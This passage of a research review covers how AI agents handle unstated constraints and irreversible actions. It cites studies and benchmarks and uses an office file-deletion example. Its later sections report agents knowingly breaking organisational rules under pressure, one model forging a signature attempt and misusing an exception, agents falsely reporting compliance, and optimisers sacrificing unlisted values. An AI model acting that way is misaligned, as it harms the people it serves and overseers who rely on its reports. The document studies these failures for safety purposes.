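The researchers found the same bias in a simulation of asking people about their preferences. The learner could ask about 200 gambles, each offering a chance to win one amount and otherwise lose another, and the simulated person accepted or declined each one it asked about. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Questions chosen to be informative worked well when the simulated person followed that theory. But when she followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes people's actual choices better, the learner predicted her choices less accurately after those questions than after random ones.

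Sloman and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming more noise. When they raised the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 in the linear tests, the bias disappeared, and the largest gap between the model and the truth, on their information-based measure, fell from 4.44 to 1.85. They got almost the same improvement when they repeated the tests with measurements chosen under the lower noise level, so nearly all of it came from the wider predictions rather than from better-chosen measurements. In the cornering example, assuming more noise would leave the line roughly where it is and widen the margin around it. A manufacturer that respects the margin would be safer, but it would need more ratings before it could accept a program.

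Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the prediction error into three parts. If *f*⋆ is the truth, *f̄* the best prediction the model can make and *f̂* the one it learned, then

$$E(\hat f-f_\star)^2=E(\bar f-f_\star)^2+E(\hat f-\bar f)^2+2\,E(\bar f-f_\star)(\hat f-\bar f)$$

For the two-ended plan, the three parts are 1/180, 5/180 and 0. The first comes from using a straight line, and no choice of ratings can remove it. The second comes from putting the ratings in the wrong places. The third is zero for this line, but with more complicated models it can be positive, if the learner's error adds to the model's error, or negative, if it partly cancels it.

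R-IDeA selects measurements that are informative, resemble the cases in which people will use the model, and make the errors cancel where possible. Across 20 runs of fitting a straight line to a curve with ten measurements, choosing only for information gave more error than choosing at random, and R-IDeA gave the least. With suitable settings, R-IDeA also did best at locating sources of sound and predicting the concentration of a drug in the blood.

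With other settings, R-IDeA did worse than random choice in all three kinds of test, for instance when it gave too little weight to representative measurements of drug concentration. The researchers don't yet have a reliable way to choose the settings in advance. A simpler safeguard is to take a few measurements on randomly chosen cases and compare the results with the model's predictions. For example, one batch of ratings at half speed would show the car manufacturer that its line was wrong.

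Both R-IDeA and random choice need a description of the cases in which the model will be used. If that description covers only motorways, the model can still be wrong about mountain roads.

### What the objective leaves out

An incomplete objective can become harmful as the agent gets better at pursuing it, even if the task and surroundings stay the same. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world where a person cares about several attributes but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Raising one attribute uses resources that could have gone to another.

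Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement.

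Suppose each attribute starts at 4.5 and can't fall below zero. The table shows a system that treats the two attributes in each pair equally.

| Stage | Each attribute in the objective | Each attribute left out | Score on the objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.50 | 4.50 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.45 | 4.50 | 10.9 | 19.9 |
| Later | 6.40 | 3.00 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
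| Later still | 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. A weak optimiser that stops at the second row nearly reaches that total. A stronger one continues, and its last step adds 0.14 to the score by taking 2 from the attributes the designers left out. The score rises at every stage, so designers who watch only the score get no warning. To see the problem, they would have to notice that diversity or well-being was falling, or that small gains in the score had begun to require large losses elsewhere.

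Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. More exactly, for every level of value *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* must be compact (bounded and including its edges). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, a robot optimising any fixed objective that leaves something out will eventually push the total value to the person below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method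 the robot uses.

The first condition usually holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the one before. It fails if the person values two attributes equally and can always exchange one for the other at the same rate. A robot could then raise one by 1,000 and lower the other by 1,000 without changing the total. The second condition depends on how far the attributes can fall. In the recommendation example, the floor at zero limits the damage to 3.9. In the household assistant example, the couple's care account can't go below zero, but their debts could keep growing.

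A constraint raises one of these floors. If the recommendation system must keep both diversity and well-being at 4 or above, the total ends at 19.7, so even a rough limit prevents most of the harm. If the designers protect only diversity, well-being still falls to zero and the total ends at 17.0. A task-directed learner that has found one of two relevant constraints therefore does better than one that has found neither, but a strong optimiser will still use up whatever the missing constraint would have protected.

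Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a robot that leaves everything outside its objective unchanged, much as Zhang and colleagues' robot leaves unknown features locked. Every gain in the score is then a real gain. In the example, the system would stop at 19.9. But it is difficult to make a robot hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is for the person to keep changing the robot's objective. At each check, she includes the attributes that would currently add the most value for the resources they use. Total value is then guaranteed to rise for a while if the robot meets two conditions: it changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and it lowers other attributes only when this helps with the ones in its objective. Without the second condition, the robot might ruin something for a tiny gain before the next check, and the safest choice would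 be to switch it off at once.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible total. The person includes the attribute that would add the most value for its resources and the one that would add the least, and the robot holds the rest constant while it rebalances those two. In the example, this takes three instructions, each mentioning at most two attributes.

| Instruction | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
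|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 18.00 |
| Raise revenue and engagement | 5.45 | 5.45 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 19.91 |
| Rebalance revenue and diversity | 5.00 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 19.95 |
| Rebalance engagement and well-being | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |

The agent never needs a complete objective, but the person has to know the state of all four attributes at every check. Community well-being is hard to measure, so she may not realise when to include it.

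## Acting safely on what has not been asked

However well an agent chooses its questions, it will start work without knowing some of the constraints. It can fill many of these gaps by updating its incomplete objective as it works, but an update comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a folder. The agent therefore needs a rule for acting when it doesn't know whether it has permission. One rule is to lock everything by default, but this prevents a lot of useful work, so researchers have looked for rules that prevent less of it.

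### Asking a mentor about permanent mistakes

Learning by trial and error works when an agent can recover from any single mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can't recover from some mistakes but can ask a mentor. In each of *T* rounds, the agent meets a situation *x* and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do there. The payoff *μ* of an action is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through every round is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's product and its own:

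$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

Here *π^m* is the mentor's policy and *a* is the agent's action. Small risks compound quickly because the probabilities for each round are multiplied. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 rounds without a failure.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

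Even with this assumption, they prove that if the agent asks the mentor in an ever smaller share of rounds as the job gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, then, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Suppose there are 10,000, and in each one a coin toss has decided which of two actions is safe. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent works for a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it never asks anything, so it has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk of a wrong guess is 1 in 40,000, which leaves the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.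 (The figures are invented, but they follow the proof.)

This agent fails because the mentor's choices have no pattern. The positive result covers mentors whose policy belongs to a known class of rules that a program could learn by standard methods if no mistake were permanent. For example, the mentor might delete every file older than a certain age, and the agent would have to learn only that age. One version of the result requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations that its rules can sort in every possible way. The VC dimension of the age rules is 1, because none of them deletes a newer file and keeps an older one. This version also requires that the situations don't cluster too tightly. Another version allows situations to arrive in any order but requires a stricter condition on the rules.

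The agent keeps a weight for each candidate rule, lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a rule with a high weight. Before acting, it also checks whether the situation is familiar. If the rule recommends deleting a folder, the agent looks for the most similar folder that the mentor deleted when the agent asked for help. If that folder is too different, the agent asks the mentor again. Similar folders that the mentor kept don't count as support for deleting.

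The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the risk of each one. If a single number describes each situation, an agent that runs for a million rounds makes on the order of 100 mistakes, each with a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The total risk is about 1%, and the agent asks the mentor in a tenth of the rounds. Over a billion rounds, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but it uses a stricter test of familiarity, so the total risk falls to 0.1%. It then asks in 3% of the rounds. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.) The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be just as careless.

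### When one act changes everything after it

An agent also has to get its work done, and what it does today can change the situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. An agent with no outside help can't tell which is which, and it can't safely find out by trying because it can't undo its choice.

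Regret here compares how well the mentor and the agent would do if each started from the same place and worked separately for *T* rounds. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is close to the maximum. Under some earlier definitions, that agent would count as a success, because its behaviour is compared with the best available in Hell.

They prove that an agent using the same two-part method earns nearly as much as the mentor. As the job gets longer, its average regret per round and its rate of asking both fall towards zero. The conditions are much the same as before, and the agent needs no prior knowledge of its surroundings.

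The number of questions can still be very large. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million rounds asks about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, but about 534,000 if describing it takes ten numbers. The agent also has to measure the similarity between situations perfectly and observe everything relevant about its own. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected before the agent starts could greatly reduce the number of questions.

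The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) recognises unfamiliar situations without measuring their distance from familiar ones. It earns rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world also allows for a very bad reward, say −100. Experience makes it confident that familiar behaviour will continue to earn good rewards, but in a new situation it can't rule out the −100. When the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. An agent that otherwise expects the maximum reward would hand over control at about a 2% chance of a permanent −100.

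Ebtekar and Cohen prove that no event with a simple description happens while the agent is choosing for itself unless a mentor has already caused one like it. This gives little protection against repeated acts, such as deleting a folder after a mentor has deleted one. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

### What this means for putting questions off

These results support waiting to ask a question until the answer matters, as the careful office agent did with the quarterly spreadsheets. For this to work, the agent has to recognise when the answer matters and ask before it acts.

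An agent learns to ask less often only when a constraint follows a pattern it can learn. The manager's view of temporary files probably does. Legal holds depend on who is suing whom, so an agent that sees only names, sizes and dates is much like the one facing 10,000 coin tosses. Local generalization also fails, because two folders can look identical when only one is under a hold. Unless the agent can consult the legal department's list, it could ask about folders for years without learning to judge the next one.

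Putting off a question also depends on having someone to answer it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor. In each round, the agent can abstain for a reward of 0 or carry out a plan that earns at most 1 but may do unlimited damage. The plan works well in familiar situations.

Caution is provably necessary when very unfamiliar situations are common enough, because an agent that always acts in the first round can then have an infinite expected loss. But caution isn't enough if every situation is far from anything familiar. A plan might be worth 1 each time or might be disastrous, and the agent can't find out without taking the risk. Abstaining teaches it nothing, so after 1,000 refusals it knows as little as at the start and may have given up a reward of 1,000.

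With a more ordinary mix of situations, Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only in situations similar to those it knows, and stops acting wherever the results show harm. Its average loss then falls towards zero, though slowly if describing a situation takes many numbers. The method needs a safe way to abstain, which the household assistant lacks when a mortgage payment is due.

### Penalising lost options

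An agent can protect some things without asking anybody, by avoiding acts that it can't undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for every state of the world that its action puts out of reach. Let *R(x;y)* be the agent's ability to get from state *x* to state *y*, which in the simplest case is 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. The penalty for being in state *s* instead of a baseline state *s′* is

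$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\bigr)$$

where *S* is the set of all states. Suppose a drive holds a cache, an old project folder and last year's lunch menus. Each can be present or absent, which makes eight states. Programs can rebuild the cache, but nobody can restore the other two.

| What the agent deletes | States it can no longer reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
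| Cache | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Project folder | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| Lunch menus | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| Folder and menus | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

The designer multiplies the penalty by a number *β* before subtracting it. If deleting the folder earns 10 and deleting the cache earns 8, as in the earlier calculation, deleting the cache scores higher for any *β* above 4. The agent then leaves the folder alone, even though it has no information about legal holds. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent crossing a room walks around a vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is high enough.

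The penalty is the same for deleting evidence in a lawsuit as for deleting old lunch menus. Suppose the cache is gone and deleting either of the other items would earn 10. The agent deletes the folder if *β* is below 20, and won't delete even the menus if *β* is above 20. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using people's feedback to give some states more weight, but then the agent has to ask questions again. In this example, each permanent deletion also adds less to the penalty than the one before. The first adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and on a larger drive the third would add 0.125.

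The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline it compares the world with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back to be broken because it would have broken without the agent's help.

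Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action, including its delayed effects, with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, relative reachability led to near-optimal behaviour in all three main test environments. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed when the agent had to push a box out of its way. It gave every push the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shortest path and left the box stuck in a corner.

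Some harms escape the penalty even with the better baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car closes off no options. Opening the salary files carries no penalty either, because it leaves the files unchanged. The agent also can't calculate the penalty exactly for any real storage drive, because it would have to consider every pair of states, and 20 files already make more than a million states.

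### When correction comes too late

Keeping options open is useful because people may change an agent's goal later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that learns its true goal only after a delay. If it has a probability *p* of learning the goal at each step, its best policy until then is to maximise

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

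where the first average is the reward it expects in its current state and the second is how well it could do from there once it knew the goal. The sooner the agent expects a new goal, the more it should give up now to keep its options open.

They tested a related penalty, which discourages changes in the agent's ability to pursue 20 random goals. In a small simulated world where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, they revealed one of 1,000 random goals at the tenth step. The penalised agent did better than an ordinary one for 78% of the goals. In another world, where the danger was bumping into a person, it did better for only 49%, and they don't know why the results differed. In both worlds, the penalised agent did far better when the true goal included a penalty for the specific harm.

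In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves a limit on what later correction can achieve. He measures regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results. If any goal and its exact opposite are both possible, and the agent can't learn which is right, no policy can guarantee regret below one half.

Correction improves this if the agent can still go back. Suppose a supervisor corrects it after *t* steps and it could return to its starting state in *k* more. The worst-case loss is then at most

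$$1-\gamma^{t+k}$$

where *γ* is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With *γ* = 0.99, ten steps before correction and five to return, the limit is 14%. If correction takes 100 steps, it rises to 65%.

No such limit exists when the agent has to make an irreversible choice at the start. If it must immediately delete one of two folders, then whichever it picks, the loss is already as large as it can be under some possible goal, and correcting the agent one step later doesn't help. Turner assumes an ideal supervisor who can give the agent any policy, and an agent that doesn't avoid correction, so the result would be no better in practice. An agent should therefore ask about irreversible acts first, even if it expects frequent supervision later.

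### A procedure for a change of task

Together, these findings suggest what an agent should do when somebody gives it a new task:

1. Plan for the new task under different answers to its undecided questions, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does, and list every undecided item that one of the best plans would change.
2. For each item, find the most similar case in which the person allowed the same action.
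3. Work out whether anybody could restore the item after an objection. If not, the earlier permission counts only if it also covered something that nobody could restore.
4. Act on the items with a close enough permission. Act on unfamiliar ones only if the effects are fully reversible, and report them. Ask about the rest if the answer is worth the person's time, and otherwise leave them alone.

The fourth step is less strict than a default lock because it allows some reversible changes without permission. A designer who thinks people won't read the reports should keep the lock.

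The office agent's next job is to move the shared drive to a new server and drop everything out of date. The company will wipe the old server on Friday, so the agent can preserve an item only by copying it across. The agent finds 60 out-of-date items whose status is undecided.

| Items | Similar permission? | Can anybody restore them? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 caches | Yes | Yes, programs rebuild them | Drops them |
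| 10 old installers | Yes, for others with no backup | No | Drops them |
| 11 drafts | No | Yes, for 30 days | Drops and reports them |
| 1 folder called "cache" from the firm the company bought | Only for caches that programs rebuild | No | Asks |
| 8 others, including a mailbox and a folder of quarterly spreadsheets | No | No | Asks |

Suppose people still need four of the 60 items: one draft, the misnamed folder, the mailbox and the spreadsheets. Dropping an item that nobody needs is worth 1, and losing a needed one for good is worth −100. Restoring the draft takes 2 of somebody's time, and answering one message about all nine doubtful items takes 4. (The figures are invented.)

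| How the agent decides | Needless refusals | Needed items lost for good | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats anything not forbidden as permitted | 0 | 3 | −246 |
| Checks only familiarity, going by names | 16 | 1 | −60 |
| Checks only reversibility | 16 | 0 | 38 |
| Drops only items that somebody has cleared one by one | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the procedure, but nobody answers | 6 | 0 | 48 |
| Follows the procedure and gets an answer | 0 | 0 | 50 |

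The agent that checks only names deletes the acquired firm's finished work, and the one that checks only reversibility keeps ten useless installers. The full procedure can still fail if the agent's information is wrong. For example, it will delete the mailbox if it wrongly believes the mailbox is backed up.

The six needless refusals are a small loss here, and the one message that avoids them gains only 2 overall. If the agent had to ask about each of the nine items separately, at a loss of 2 per question, asking would lose more than it gained, so the agent should copy all nine without asking. But if keeping the six useless items loses 6 every month, the refusals add up to a loss of 72 in a year, which one message would have prevented.

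On these figures, an agent should permanently delete something without asking only if the chance that anybody needs it is below about 1%. Three of the nine doubtful items matter, so the agent is right to be cautious with all nine. If only one installer in 1,000 mattered, refusing to delete an installer would lose about 0.9 on average.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests an AI supervisor that watches an office agent and can replace one of its irreversible actions per run. The supervisor loses credit for missing a mistake and for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a way of detecting unfamiliar situations, warns that false alarms can also train operators to ignore alerts.

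## What language-model agents do with constraints outside their instructions

Unlike the robot with the switch, which knew nothing about carpets or boxes until somebody told it, a language model starts with broad knowledge of human norms from its training text. If a manager asks one whether an assistant should delete files under a legal hold, it will answer no. But its training can't have included which folders are under hold at her company, so it has to look them up or ask. Even an agent that has this information may delete a folder that is under hold.

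An agent that deletes a folder may therefore never have learned of the hold, or may have learned of it and deleted the folder anyway. Asking better questions would help only in the first case.

### Finding constraints nobody mentioned

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents look for requirements that users leave out. Each of its 205 scenarios, set on a simulated iPhone, has a simple request and some unstated requirements that the agent could discover by checking the phone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The phone is set to stereo with the balance shifted to the right, so the agent has to switch to mono and centre the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to restart it.

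Another of their examples, a request to delete old documents to free up space, resembles the office agent's job. A careful agent checks for backups first. The simulated phone deletes a file the same way whether or not a backup exists, so an agent that skips the check gets no warning.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each one. More thinking time added at most 1.5 percentage points to any model's score. In the 156 partly successful runs the researchers examined, one common failing was that the agent acted before checking things like the calendar or the current settings. Thinking longer may have helped so little because an agent can't work out a setting it hasn't read.

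The 48.3% does not estimate how often agents succeed at everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and another passed, and their agents could not ask the user anything. The models also date from early 2026 or before. But *BlindToChange* (2026) notes that agents in two other benchmarks with unstated constraints also tended not to look for missing information, even when a single tool call would have revealed it. Its own tests found the same tendency in agents searching the web for facts that change over time.

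Checking for constraints doesn't help if the agent's tools don't show the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces PhantomPolicy, a benchmark built from such cases. In one, a user asks the agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with ordinary names. One contains pay guidance that only managers and the human resources department may see, but the restriction doesn't appear in anything the agent can read.

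Five models broke a policy in 90–98% of the 60 risky cases. This is weak evidence about their ability to learn constraints, because the information they needed wasn't available to them. They could still have asked before sharing the files, although Wu and Gong's standard instructions told them to get things done without unnecessary questions.

Wu and Gong then added general rules about sharing to the instructions, without revealing which files or people the rules covered. Violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. With the rules, the rate was 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but still 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The rules may have helped by making the agents consider that a file could be restricted. The researchers didn't count how often the agents refused harmless requests, so it is unclear how much useful work the rules prevented.

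A separate program that checked each action against a database of the hidden facts caught 88% of the violations and raised five false alarms in nearly 300 safe runs. A filter that read only the visible text caught 40%. The database was complete, which a real company's records rarely are. Still, if a company already records who may see a file, checking those records can spare its staff many questions.

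### Asking about what is missing

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps agents complete tasks. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that the models could usually do, then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows results for four of their five models on 100 tasks that required several software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

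| Model | Runs in which it asked | Questions in each of those runs | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 1.10 | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.73 | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 1.11 | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1.05 | 44% | 65% |

One question was often enough for an agent to complete a task it would otherwise have failed. GPT-5.2 asked over twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5 in total, yet both models' success rates rose by 32 percentage points. On programming tasks, though, GPT-5.2 benefited from its readiness to ask. It asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and did not improve.

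Pu and colleagues also varied how valuable the user's time seemed. In one version, they told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, waiting for questions. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. In another, they told it that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124. Describing the user in words was enough to make the model more selective, without a formula for the value of information.

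The "constraints" that Pu and colleagues removed were often details, such as whether "top customers" means those who spend most or those who order most often. In half of the 100 tasks in the table, agents had failed every preliminary trial without the missing information.

Prohibitions are different because an agent can finish a task without being told about them. Across Huang and colleagues' 20,160 runs, missing or vague constraints lowered the share of runs that complied by 73 percentage points but the share that finished by only 2.1. To estimate how much the agents' questions could have helped, they replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result under complete instructions. This recovered unfinished work but left most of the violations.

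Agents seem to ask questions mainly when they are stuck. How often they asked depended more on the harness (the software that manages a model's tools and context) than on the model. A designer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without replacing the model.

*EComAgentBench* (2026) found that shopping agents did worse on requests with more implicit requirements. Seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy when a request had at most one implicit requirement, and 27.2% when it had three or more. Agents that asked questions early nearly always finished, but they did no better on the implicit requirements than agents that searched for longer.

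Dong and colleagues had their agents calculate whether each question was worth asking. In one test, a correct guess about an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, with the same penalty for each question. The agent rightly asked more about the diagnosis, and kept asking for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped. But the method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. The table shows its scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

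| Penalty per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0, by never asking |

An agent with accurate probabilities would never do worse on average than one that asks nothing, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. The negative score suggests the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. A designer who uses this method where interruptions are a serious burden should first check the model's estimates against real outcomes.

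Newer models still have trouble choosing which questions to ask. Tang and colleagues gave agents planning tasks that included important facts and similar but irrelevant ones. Each agent could ask questions, submit a plan, and revise it up to twice if the person rejected it.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Last plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
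| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the agents had all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions but improved a great deal once somebody rejected its plans. Rejection is useful for learning if a person sees the plan before the agent acts, but it comes too late if the manager finds out only after the office agent has emptied the folder.

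People were also less helpful than simulated users. When a plan was wrong, 43% of the replies from 19 volunteers left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the replies from an ordinary simulated user. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how much an agent gains from each exchange.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents had a way to ask for help but rarely used it at the right time. Researchers then trained a medium-sized model with a reward for asking for missing information and avoiding needless questions, and its judgement improved. But the agents in those tasks could never succeed without the missing information. A model trained this way might still not ask whether files are under a legal hold, because a hold would never stop it from deleting them to free space.

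### Knowing a rule and following it

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when they can easily find a rule but can't finish the job without breaking it. Its 97 scenarios take place in seven invented organisations with staff directories, internal documents and chat messages. One rule, for example, protects mailboxes under a litigation hold. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent can't contact them. It can either do part of the job and report back, or break the rule and finish.

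The researchers put the same rule in different places. In one version, the user states the rule and identifies the items it covers. In another, the rule is in an internal document that the task points to, and the agent can use its work tools to find out whether it applies. They also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. In the runs with pressure, the agent is told at the start to finish the job. If it stops early, an automated message tells it to continue, up to six times. The message is labelled as not coming from the user, so the agent has no reason to read it as permission.

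The table shows the average results for 12 open models, from 13,968 runs in all. Its last column applies them to the earlier backup server example, where learning whether a hold applied was worth 7, assuming the agent would respect the hold. A hold applies in 30% of cases, and deleting a held copy loses 100. If the agent deletes held copies anyway with probability *v*, learning whether a hold applies is worth only 7 − 30*v*.

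| Where the rule was | Pressure to finish | Runs that broke the rule | Value of the answer on the backup server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | No | 4.7% | 5.6 |
| User's instructions | Yes | 8.5% | 4.5 |
| Internal document | No | 32.2% | −2.7 |
| Internal document | Yes | 43.6% | −6.1 |

If *v* is above about 23%, the company would do better with an agent that never looks into the hold and always leaves the copy alone. The formulas for the value of information don't allow for this, because they assume the agent chooses the best act once it has the answer.

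The result also complicates the advice to show an agent the legal department's list of held files so that it needn't keep asking the manager, because the agent may follow the list less reliably than it would follow her answers. It might be safer to copy the relevant entries into the agent's instructions for each job, or to have the storage system block the deletion of any file on the list.

The models differed widely. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50–66% of runs and the other six in 0.5–6.2%, so none was close to the average of 32.2%. The model gpt-oss-120b broke 12.9% of the user's rules and 64.9% of the document rules, rising to 89.7% of document rules under pressure. GLM 5.3 broke only 1.0% of document rules even under pressure. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the pressure or the position of the rule. Lee and colleagues used only one harness and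 tested no closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Very few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the agent had been shown the text of the rule before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for going ahead.

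In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to make a research payment that needed two signatures but had only one. It tried to sign in an authorised person's name, but the tool rejected it. After the second automated message, it noted that an exception in the procedure applied only to payments the bank had returned, but used it to pay anyway. When the user had stated the rule, the same model refused to pay through all six messages.

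Part of the gap between documents and users may arise because an agent that reads a document has to work out that a particular payment is covered, while the user's version identifies the payment. The agents' notes suggest that this is not the main cause. The experiment provides little evidence about how well agents find rules, since each task pointed to the right document, which an agent might never open on a real shared drive.

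Half of the extra violations under pressure happened before the agent received any automated reminders, when it had only the initial instructions to finish. Removing the reminders would therefore prevent at most half of these extra violations.

An agent's own report is also an unreliable safeguard. In 12 of 20 sampled violations by Gemma 4 26B, the final report falsely stated that the agent had complied. The procedure for a change of task let an agent make some reversible changes if it reported them, so a designer who follows it should get the record of changes from the storage system, not the agent.

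Agents can also stop following a rule partway through a conversation. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a long software investigation. The rules included requirements, such as putting an incident number in every response, and prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. Mistral Large 3 always included the incident number, but it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of conversations at the fifth turn, 33% at the sixteenth and 20% at the twenty-fifth.

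Gamage's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Gamage tested 12 models but tracked individual rules in only four. Most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points, with a smaller decline in Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other prohibitions stayed high, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of its 363 trials. Nobody has shown that compliance with a ban on deleting held files would decline in the same way. Repeating important prohibitions during a long job, as Gamage recommends, is still an easy precaution.

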